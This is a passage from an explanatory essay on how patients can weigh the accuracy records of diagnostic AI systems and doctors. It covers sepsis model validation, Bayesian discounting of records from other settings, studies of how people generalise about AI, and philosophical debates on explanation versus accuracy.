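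New equipment can lower accuracy too. An image-reading network learns which patterns of colour and brightness went with melanoma in its training photographs. Another camera may make the same mole look redder or darker, so the network may give a different answer. A dermatologist would usually notice if yellow light had changed the mole's colour, and allow for it. Accuracy can also fall when a hospital replaces a scanner.

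### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known example of a performance record that didn't transfer is Epic Systems' model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, and the model uses a patient's health record to predict the condition. Epic, an American company that sells electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an external validation, a test on patients from outside the places that supplied the training data. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 38,455 hospital stays and found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better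 than a coin toss.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis of its sepsis model but objects to the company's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. A later study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. The model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across the external tests cited in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

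In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The old version ran silently alongside it, so both scored the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Judging Epic's current model by the 2021 study therefore underrates it.

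The new version's results still varied a lot between sites. To compare them, the researchers chose a cut-off for each site that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cut-off score (0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
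| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

With these cut-offs, a patient with a score of 20 would set off an alert in Michigan but not at the other three sites. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but its alerts are less often right than Oregon's because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth. One record covers every copy of an AI system only if the copies are identical, and these four were not, because each site had tuned the model.

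The 60% also excludes some patients. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out people who already met the criteria for sepsis by then and had no count. They made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. If the model missed all of them, it caught about 42% of cases there rather than 60%.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three standard definitions of sepsis. The hospital group had trained the model on the definition that gave 0.89. By that definition, the AUC was 0.92 among patients who went home from the emergency department but only 0.75 among those admitted from it. The overall figure is high partly because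 two thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. For a patient ill enough to be admitted, 0.75 is the more relevant figure.

Differences between demographic groups were smaller. Dutta and colleagues report AUCs of 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients, and 0.90 for women and 0.88 for men. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those expected from the groups' different rates of sepsis.

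A patient also needs to know which version the hospital runs. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations used the second version in August 2025 and more than 100 still used the first. Responding to a recent meta-analysis critical of such models, an Epic spokesperson told the reporter Vaidya that most of the studies in it had tested first-generation models. This is a fair defence of the second version, but it doesn't help patients at hospitals that still use the first.

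Some models transfer well, so it would be wrong to dismiss every record from elsewhere. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested a model from Duke Health, a university health system, in the emergency departments of a community system. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at all four sites.

### Updates and gradual change

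An update can improve a system's overall accuracy and still make its diagnoses worse for some patients. If a new version gets 920 of 1,000 cases right instead of 900, it may have fixed 50 old mistakes and introduced 30 new ones. A patient whose case is like one of those 30 was better off with the old version.

A manufacturer can give the FDA an advance plan for updates, which the agency calls a predetermined change control plan. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that stay within it without a new application each time. This suits software that changes often, but it means the FDA approves a way of testing future versions before anyone knows their results. The current version of an "FDA-authorised"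 device may not have existed when the agency reviewed it, so Ruth should ask for the results of the version that will read her photograph.

Accuracy can also drift while the software stays the same, because patients, equipment and medical practice change. Dutta and colleagues looked for drift week by week and found none, but their study lasted less than six months.

An AI system can change the data used to score it. In Wong's study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture (a test for microbes in blood or other body fluids). An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think the effect was probably limited, because sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old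 one.

### The person using the system

Software that does well in tests may do much worse when ordinary people use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They asked 1,298 UK adults to name possible conditions and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web search.

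When researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did better than these users at naming conditions and about equally well at choosing care.

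In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less than when they had the full scenario. Often the user had left out necessary information, as in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Users' final answers included a relevant condition less often still, by at least another 34 points. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were not much good at picking the right ones. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

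More conventional tests wouldn't have revealed the problem. The models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of their users got the matching scenario right. Another language model playing the patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

The gap in naming conditions may be somewhat exaggerated because an answer counted as correct if any condition listed was relevant. This favours long lists, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. The gap in choosing care, which is smaller, doesn't have this problem. Participants were also imagining symptoms they had read about rather than feeling them.

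The study took place in 2024, and current models are far more capable. But the models it tested already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had all the facts, so greater medical knowledge would not by itself have closed the gap. A model that asks better questions and gives a more definite answer might close it. Finding out requires testing it with ordinary users, as Bean and colleagues recommend. DERM's record has a similar limit for Ruth. It comes from referred patients, so it is weak evidence about a phone photograph of a mole that no doctor has seen.

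### How a physician's record goes out of date

A dermatologist who has spent ten years in a melanoma clinic may have an excellent record there but be less good at recognising a rare infection. A doctor who trained mainly on pale skin may miss melanomas on dark skin. Unlike fixed software, doctors can adapt to unfamiliar diseases and patients, but a past record doesn't show how quickly a particular doctor will.

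Experience can make an old record too pessimistic. The Polish doctors who raised their adenoma detection rates, for example, were better than their old rates suggested. But doctors don't always improve with time, as the mammogram readers showed.

Fatigue lowers a doctor's accuracy within a single day. Krupinski and colleagues (2010) had 40 radiologists and trainees look for fractures on X-rays before and after a day's work, and their AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.852. A record from ordinary practice already includes readings doctors made both rested and tired, so Ruth needn't adjust it for a normal appointment. A record from a test that doctors took while well rested might slightly overstate their usual accuracy.

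Working with AI may also weaken a doctor's own skill. In a 2025 study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients beforehand and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

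This was a before-and-after comparison, so different patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. It should still worry patients, because if the fall is real and Corley and colleagues' estimate of 3% per percentage point holds here, patients examined without AI would have about a 20% higher risk of later cancer than before. A doctor's record from before AI may therefore overstate how well that doctor now performs when the AI is out of order. Similarly, a record that a doctor built with AI's help doesn't show how well either would do alone.

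### Giving an old record less weight

Ruth doesn't have to accept or reject an old record completely. She can discount it by multiplying its counts by a weight *w* between 0 and 1 before adding them to her prior. Statisticians call this a power prior. If the old record has S successes and F failures, and the local one has s and f, then:

Expected success rate = (a + wS + s) / (a + b + w(S + F) + s + f)

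Suppose a system got 900 of 1,000 cases right elsewhere but only 5 of the first 10 at Ruth's clinic. She starts with the same Beta(8, 2) prior as before:

| Weight on the old record | The 1,000 old cases count as | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65.0% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 85.8% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 89.0% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 89.5% |

If she gives the old record full weight, the poor local results barely change her estimate. If she gives it a weight of 0.1, they lower the estimate to about 86%, and if she ignores it, the ten local cases and her prior give 65%.

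The weight should depend on how much accuracy usually differs between settings. An old record has two sources of uncertainty: luck in the original sample, and a possible difference between the old setting and the new one. If the success rate is *p*, the old record has *n* cases, and rates in two settings typically differ by *d* (the standard deviation of the difference), then the record is worth roughly this many local cases:

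p(1 − p) / [p(1 − p)/n + d²]

Dividing the result by *n* gives the weight. For the record of 900 out of 1,000:

| Typical difference between settings | Worth in local cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 474 | 0.47 |
| 3 percentage points | 91 | 0.09 |
| 5 percentage points | 35 | 0.03 |
| 10 percentage points | 9 | 0.01 |

A weight of 0.1 therefore makes sense if rates typically differ by about three points. Making the old record longer soon stops helping, because at that difference even a million cases elsewhere would be worth no more than 100 local ones. A longer record should therefore get a lower weight per case.

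In the sepsis results, the second version's specificity was 83%, 88%, 94% and 96% at the four sites, so two sites typically differed by about 8 points. With a difference that large, the formula implies that results from thousands of patients without sepsis at one site would be only as informative about a second site as results from about a dozen such patients there. Four sites are too few for a precise figure, and a record from a similar hospital deserves more weight. Michigan and Oregon, whose data each came from a single large referral hospital, differed by 5 points, and the other two sites differed by only 2.

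The weakness of a fixed weight is that it stays the same however badly the old and new results disagree. If the system's rate at Ruth's clinic were 90%, it would get 5 or fewer right out of 10 only about once in 600 tries. That is strong evidence that the old record doesn't apply, so an estimate of 86% looks too generous. Ruth could instead start with a 50% chance that the record applies in full and a 50% chance that it is irrelevant. After the ten local cases, the chance that it applies falls to about 3%, and the expected success rate is about 66%. Even if she had started out 90% sure that the record applied, the expected success rate would be about 70%.

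When there are no local results, discounting also has little effect on the expected rate, which is 89.1% at a weight of 0.1 and 89.9% at full weight. It does make Ruth less certain of that rate. If she has a specific reason to expect worse results, such as a blurred photograph, she should lower the estimate, ideally by using the system's results on blurred photographs.

Clinics can collect local cases, which patients can rarely do themselves. Mass General Brigham ran the sepsis model for months without showing clinicians its scores, to measure the model's accuracy before anyone relied on it. Ruth can ask whether her clinic has tested its skin software in a similar way, and how many melanomas the test included.

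### How people generalise from what they have seen

People also have to judge how far success at one task predicts success at another. If a chatbot has explained Ruth's blood test well and written her a good letter to her insurer, she may expect it to assess a mole well too. Research suggests people tend to treat an AI's abilities as more uniform than they are.

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set of 12 questions, participants estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. The researchers analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates ability from question difficulty. Participants expected an AI's abilities in the four topics to be much more closely correlated than a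 person's, although the researchers had matched the AI systems' actual scores to people's. Many participants saw the true scores after every set, but even after 16 sets their estimates of the AI's accuracy in each topic stayed too close to its overall average.

People also assume that tasks that are hard for humans are hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this "human projection". They gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, and its mistakes were unrelated to how hard the problems were for people. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems people find hard. They also lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem than after a hard one.

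In another experiment, people repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a human or an AI. The AI got 66% of both easy and hard problems right, while humans got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best choice was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. After 60 choices with feedback, 34% of participants whose AI had a name and a chatty style still chose it for everything, compared with 15% of those whose AI was presented as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. A patient would make the equivalent mistake by assuming that a system that recognises rare diseases must also be reliable on ordinary rashes.

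Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise, using questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw its answer to another question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions they kept their original estimate, so people don't generalise from everything they see. They revised their estimates more often after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one.

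The researchers then built a statistical model of these judgements to compare eight language models. If users needed to be only 50% confident before relying on an answer, GPT-4's performance matched people's expectations best. If they needed to be 99% confident, as they might for medical advice, GPT-4 came last, because its good answers led people to expect too much of it on other questions. But the scores in that comparison ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so they are only weak evidence that better models are riskier.

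In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. If someone's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, since a system that is good at one task may well be better than average at another. Its record on a different task should usually get some weight, though not much.

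Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether an AI's mistakes on easy tasks reduce people's reliance on it more than mistakes on hard ones do. They showed 577 people an AI's attempts at ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures among either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This result doesn't fit well with Dreyfuss and Raux's, although participants' general expectations of AI fell somewhat more after easy failures. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the failures followed a pattern clear enough for people to learn, whether or not it matched what humans find hard.

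Participants bid less after seeing more failures, but the drop was smaller than the AI's record would suggest. If they had expected the AI to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and had bid what that chance was worth, they would have offered about 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five. The average bids were 27 and 21 cents. Some of this caution was reasonable, because participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, while the successes they had seen came from someone else's instructions.

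## Whether a good record is enough without an explanation

Suppose Ruth finds track records for the AI and her dermatologist, and both records pass every check described so far. The AI says her mole is benign and gives no reason. The dermatologist calls it suspicious and points to the dark, uneven edge. Ruth can roughly follow the dermatologist's reasoning but not the AI's. Philosophers disagree about whether that difference should affect which of them she believes.

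### How a novice can judge an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. A novice has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in those they have to settle the matter. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of their competence (including their qualifications), their interests and biases, and their track records.

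Arguments are hard to use because they depend largely on claims that only an expert can check. Ruth can see a dark edge, but she doesn't know how often a dark edge means melanoma. If she watched the experts debate, she might notice that one always had an answer to the other's points. Goldman counts this as some evidence of expertise, but warns that quick, smooth replies may only show practice at debating.

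The number of experts on each side can mislead too because, as Goldman points out, extra experts may only repeat each other's mistakes. Financial interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a study of economic research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This doesn't show which reports were wrong, but it is a good reason to prefer independent tests of a diagnostic system to tests by its maker.

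Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't know how often an expert has been right if only experts can tell whether an answer is right, but Goldman argues that a question may be "esoteric", or beyond a novice, at one time and "exoteric" later. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will know. Someone who sees an astronomer get several such predictions right can infer that the astronomer has special knowledge, without learning any astronomy. Similarly, people who know nothing about air conditioning can tell that a repair has worked.

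This account applies less well to moles. Ruth can't tell whether a pathologist's report is right, so when she uses it to judge her dermatologist, she is checking one expert against another. Anyone can see that a patient is still well ten years after an all-clear, but most patients would have been well anyway. Goldman points out that lucky guesses are unlikely when a question has very many possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will help a patient. But the question of whether a mole is a melanoma has only two answers, and one is far more common. If 5% of moles are melanomas, someone who calls every mole harmless has an 86% chance of being right three times in a row. Ruth therefore needs proper counts rather than a few successes she happens to have seen.

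Goldman admits that novices often can't get an expert's track record. Jurors, for example, can't look up the past performance of expert witnesses. But proven experts can train others and vouch for them, so the records of a few people can support confidence in many more. Patients do something similar when they rely on a doctor's medical degree.

### The case for going by results

The philosopher Alex John London argues that accuracy should come before explanation in medical AI. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) set out his argument, then dispute it, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, though nobody is yet sure why it works. On London's view, evidence that these drugs worked was enough to justify prescribing them. Choosing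 a less accurate system because doctors can understand it means missing more disease. London says a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for the lost accuracy.

Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from coming back. The theory was easy to explain to patients, but clinical trials showed it was wrong.

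The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a lithium tablet is the same for every patient, whereas a diagnostic system gives different patients different answers. It may be wrong about Ruth for a reason that didn't affect most of the people in the test. Doctors who prescribe lithium know who took part in the trials and can judge whether a patient resembles them. A good diagnostic record includes that information too, but it doesn't show which features of Ruth's photograph led to the answer.

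The public may share some of London's priorities. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of two citizens' juries, whose members were less inclined to put explanations ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a more general theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They don't need to follow its steps. Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

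- Verification and validation: developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis: researchers test whether a result is only an artefact of the model. For a mole, they might change the lighting slightly and see whether the answer changes.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, including how well the methods behind the system have worked before.
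- Expert knowledge: specialists judge and evaluate the system.

A diagnostic track record provides validation and part of the history. Robustness tests and expert judgement help most when the record is short or comes from elsewhere.

"Most of the time" is too loose a standard for Ruth, however, because calling every mole harmless would meet it. The theory can't justify relying on a particular answer without separate figures for sensitivity and specificity, and a minimum for each.

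Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can justify trust in place of a good record. To make a black box easier to understand, developers often add a second program, which might produce a heat map of the parts of a photograph that most influenced the answer. But users can't see how the second program works either, so they need a reason to believe its output too. Durán and Jongsma accept transparency as a further indicator of reliability. At one point they call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require it.

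Believing a result is different from acting on it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors who believe the warning would give antibiotics immediately to be safe, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Similarly, Ruth may accept that her risk of melanoma is 3%, but knowing how the AI works wouldn't settle whether that risk justifies a biopsy.

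### What patients lose without a reason

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) write in *Critical Engagement* that most arguments for transparent AI concern what doctors owe their patients, such as the information needed for informed consent. One of these arguments is that unexplained results worsen care. A patient who is told she has cancer without an explanation may refuse to believe it. She may also abandon a treatment with unpleasant side effects if nobody can tell her why she needs it.

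Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors need to explain the options and their consequences rather than the algorithm. This seems right when an algorithm flags a mole as suspicious. A biopsy follows, and if the pathologist finds melanoma, the doctor can explain that finding even if nobody can explain the flag. The reply is weaker when the algorithm gives the all-clear, because no biopsy follows and the patient may never hear a reason.

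Doctors could compromise by treating the AI's answers as suggestions and acting only on those they can confirm themselves. This works well if the AI draws attention to something the doctor can recognise once it is pointed out. But it gives up the cases in which the AI is right and the doctor can't see why. In the invented comparison, the dermatologist misses 6 of 50 melanomas, and an AI with unrelated errors would flag five or six of those. If the dermatologist looked again and still found nothing suspicious in four of them, the AI would add only one or two to the total caught.

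### Whether doctors' explanations show how they decided

The demand for explanations assumes that doctors can give them. Hatherley and colleagues quote John Zerilli and co-authors, who write that people are "frequently mistaken about their real (internal) motivations" and often invent a rationalisation afterwards. Lim and colleagues add that experienced doctors may reach a conclusion without being able to explain why. Ruth's dermatologist may have reacted to an overall resemblance to melanomas seen over twenty years, and mentioned the edge because it was the easiest thing to point to.

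The dermatologist's reason can still be useful. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. If the edge is uneven, a colleague can confirm it, even if the dermatologist first noticed something else.

How much a convincing reason should raise Ruth's confidence depends on how often the same source gives convincing reasons for wrong answers. Suppose 90% of a doctor's diagnoses are right, and the doctor can give a convincing reason for 95% of the right ones. If the doctor can do the same for 90% of the wrong ones, hearing a convincing reason only raises the chance that the diagnosis is right to 90.5%. If the doctor can do so for 30% of the wrong ones, the chance rises to 96.6%.

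Language models that write justifications for another system's answers could easily do badly on this test. Lim and colleagues compare such a model to a rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend every decision. A patient who knew this would learn very little from the rhetorician's speeches, however good they were.

### When a reason reveals an exception

A record gives the accuracy for a group, and an explanation can sometimes show that a particular patient is an exception. Suppose a system is right about 90% of moles and produces a heat map for each photograph. In 950 of 1,000 test cases, the map highlights the mole, and the system is right in 92% of them. In the other 50, it highlights something else, such as a pen mark on the skin, and the system is right in only half. If the map of Ruth's photograph highlights a pen mark, she should expect an accuracy of 50% rather than 90%. That estimate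 depends on someone having scored those 50 cases. Without the counts, a strange heat map is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show how large the risk is.

Lim and colleagues argue that reasons let doctors engage critically with an AI, much as they would with a colleague. In one of their examples, a doctor favours one treatment and the AI recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition she had overlooked, and changes her mind. In another, a powerful model wrongly links a condition to a patient's ethnicity, and the doctor spots the mistake. With a black box, she would have to either ignore a source that is usually more accurate than she is or abandon her own judgement without knowing what was wrong with it.

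When a doctor and an AI disagree, good records for both let the doctor estimate the chance of disease and act on it. But that chance is an average over all their disagreements. Seeing the AI's reasons could help her tell whether it has noticed something she missed or made a mistake.

Reasons can also reveal a danger before it shows up in any record. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. The prediction fitted the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in serious danger.

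A defender of reliability can fairly reply that nobody had tested the network for that decision, so its record never supported using it that way. But a trial might have revealed the problem only after some patients were harmed. Someone who could see how the network treated asthma could have prevented that harm.

Explanations help only if they are accurate enough and doctors can use them. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the best black boxes may have no explanation that is both faithful and simple enough to follow. An explanation can also be accurate but unhelpful. In one of their examples, an AI recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy partly because the patient likes badminton. Liking badminton might be a sign of an active life, or its link to the recommendation might be a quirk of the training data.

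*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* is more optimistic and argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and AI more accurate together. The experiments that Lim and colleagues cite had mixed results. Jabbour and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations didn't improve results when clinicians didn't understand what the explanations implied. In other studies, explanations reduced over-reliance on automated systems, but the effect depended on the type of explanation and the subject.

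Lim and colleagues accept that greater accuracy may sometimes outweigh the value of understanding. They also note that critical engagement takes time, which emergency doctors may not have.

### What doctors do with answers they can't interpret

Hatherley and colleagues' main reply to London is that a more accurate system doesn't automatically lead to better care. A doctor has to interpret the answer and act on it, and may dismiss a correct one that makes no sense to her. The following invented figures show how the less accurate system could come out ahead:

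| | Black box | Interpretable system |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas the system flags, of 50 | 47 | 45 |
| Share of these flags the dermatologist overrules | 10% | 2% |
| Melanomas that lead to a biopsy | about 42 | about 44 |

If the dermatologist overruled fewer than about 6% of the black box's correct flags, the black box would again be better. Hatherley and colleagues don't show how often real doctors behave like this, and they claim only that an interpretable system may sometimes produce better results.

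Researchers could settle the matter for any two systems by giving each to a group of doctors and counting the cancers they find. The MASAI trial similarly measured how well radiologists performed with AI. So this objection is mainly a reason to want a different record, one of doctors using the AI. If a dermatologist makes the final decision about Ruth's mole, Ruth needs to know how well dermatologists do with the AI, and the AI's score alone could mislead her.

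Patients may not have to choose between accuracy and understanding. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that interpretable models can often be as accurate as black boxes, particularly on structured data such as test results. Rudin and a co-author also point to image-recognition models that developers made more interpretable without much loss of accuracy. If an interpretable system is as accurate as a black box, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the black box.

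### Goodwill and accountability

Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, argues that patients can rely on an AI but can't trust it. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do so again, but it would be odd to say he trusts her. A man who has seen the same doctor about a painful illness for 15 years does trust her, because he expects her to care what happens to him. His trust also gives her an obligation, and he can blame her if she fails to meet it. Software has no goodwill and can't take the blame for anything. Patients can still reasonably trust software in the broader sense of expecting it to be right.

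Goodwill doesn't make the dermatologist's answer more likely to be right than the record suggests. If caring about patients and fearing blame make dermatologists more careful, their records already include the benefit, and Ruth would count it twice if she trusted them more because of it. Hatherley also thinks doctors would have to defer to an AI that outperformed them. A dermatologist who cared about Ruth's interests would then use the AI.

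Accountability matters more for things that a diagnostic record leaves out, such as whether anyone will chase a lost biopsy result, notice another mole on Ruth's back or tell her about a mistake. A doctor has a duty to do these things. If a missed melanoma harms Ruth, she will also want someone to explain what happened and perhaps to compensate her. These are good reasons to prefer the dermatologist if the two records are similar. They are much weaker if the dermatologist misses far more melanomas, since few people would accept a high risk of a missed cancer to have someone accountable for it.

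People can also be accountable for an AI. Hatherley notes that after a fatal misdiagnosis, we would look to the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain. That responsibility means little if the doctor just passes on the AI's answer. Lang, in *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap*, calls blind deference to such algorithms neither feasible nor responsible.

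Hatherley deliberately leaves out trust in institutions, but this may be the kind of trust many patients have, as with the Norwegian man who trusted his hospital. A patient could trust a hospital to choose its software carefully and to answer for the results.

### What each view implies for Ruth

On Goldman's approach, Ruth would compare the two records before the two arguments. She can follow the dermatologist's reasoning more easily, but she can't judge how strong it is, and the fact that the AI gives no reason is not evidence that it is less accurate. Without a record for the dermatologist, she could consider the dermatologist's training, other doctors' opinions and whether anyone stood to gain from the answer.

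Based on the invented records, and assuming the dermatologist's and the AI's errors are unrelated, a mole that the dermatologist flags and the AI clears has about a 3% chance of being a melanoma. Ruth's risk is probably higher because her mole has changed. By London's argument, she should have a biopsy if her risk is higher than she would accept without one, regardless of who gave the better explanation. Durán and Jongsma would have her discuss that decision with a doctor, who can explain what a biopsy involves and what might happen if she waits.

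The views differ more if she has only the AI's all-clear. London's argument implies that she could accept it without an explanation if the system had a strong record on phone photographs of moles like hers. Someone who thinks good care requires an explanation would tell her to see a doctor who can give one.

If she does see the dermatologist, she could follow Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's argument and ask how well dermatologists do when they use this system. Lim and colleagues would want the dermatologist to find out what the AI's answer depended on. If the system had largely ignored the dark edge, the dermatologist could reasonably give its all-clear less weight.

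Hatherley's distinction gives Ruth a reason to find out who is responsible for her care, though it doesn't help her decide which answer is right. Before she goes home with an all-clear, she should know whom to contact if the mole changes again and who is accountable if the all-clear was wrong.

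## How patients choose when they are told a record

Few patients ever see a record of how accurate an AI system or a doctor has been. To learn how people would use one, researchers usually describe an imaginary illness, state how accurate an AI system or a doctor is, and ask participants which they would choose. In most of these experiments, a better stated record makes people more likely to choose the AI, but many participants still choose a doctor described as less accurate.

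### The same record for a doctor and a computer

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offered university students a free stress assessment by either a doctor or a computer. In both cases, they told the students that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of past cases. 40% of the students signed up when the provider was a doctor, compared with 26% when it was a computer.

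In other experiments, participants compared two providers with different accuracy rates. When both were doctors, participants preferred the more accurate one. This preference was weaker when the more accurate provider was an AI and the other was a doctor.

Track records still affected patients' choices. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed the data from Longoni and colleagues in their commentary *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider, provided the AI is better than the human*. They argued that people favoured the doctor only when the two records were equal. Longoni and colleagues replied that people treat being an AI as a drawback, which a good enough record can outweigh. Both sides accept that people weigh accuracy against having a human provider, and they differ mainly over which part of the result to emphasise.

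Longoni and colleagues traced the resistance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is unusual about a patient. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted AI more. The resistance disappeared when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

### Whether people expect more of an AI

*Trust in artificial intelligence for medical diagnoses* (Juravle, Boudouraki and colleagues, 2020) reports three online experiments. Participants trusted a first diagnosis less when it came from an AI than when it came from a doctor. A higher standard for AI doesn't seem to explain this, because participants set about the same standard for both when asked how well each would have to perform to earn their trust. Telling them that the AI outperformed the doctor didn't raise their trust in its diagnoses either. Perhaps they doubted that the AI met their standard and didn't believe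 the researchers' claim that it did.

A recent survey of patients gives a different impression. In *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, Chai, Abraham and colleagues (2026) questioned 110 men with prostate cancer who were having regular tests instead of treatment. The men could tick any number of things that would increase their trust in AI. Of the 110, 55.5% ticked proof that it was more accurate than doctors and 31.8% ticked proof that it was equally accurate, so roughly 24% or more ticked the first but not the second.

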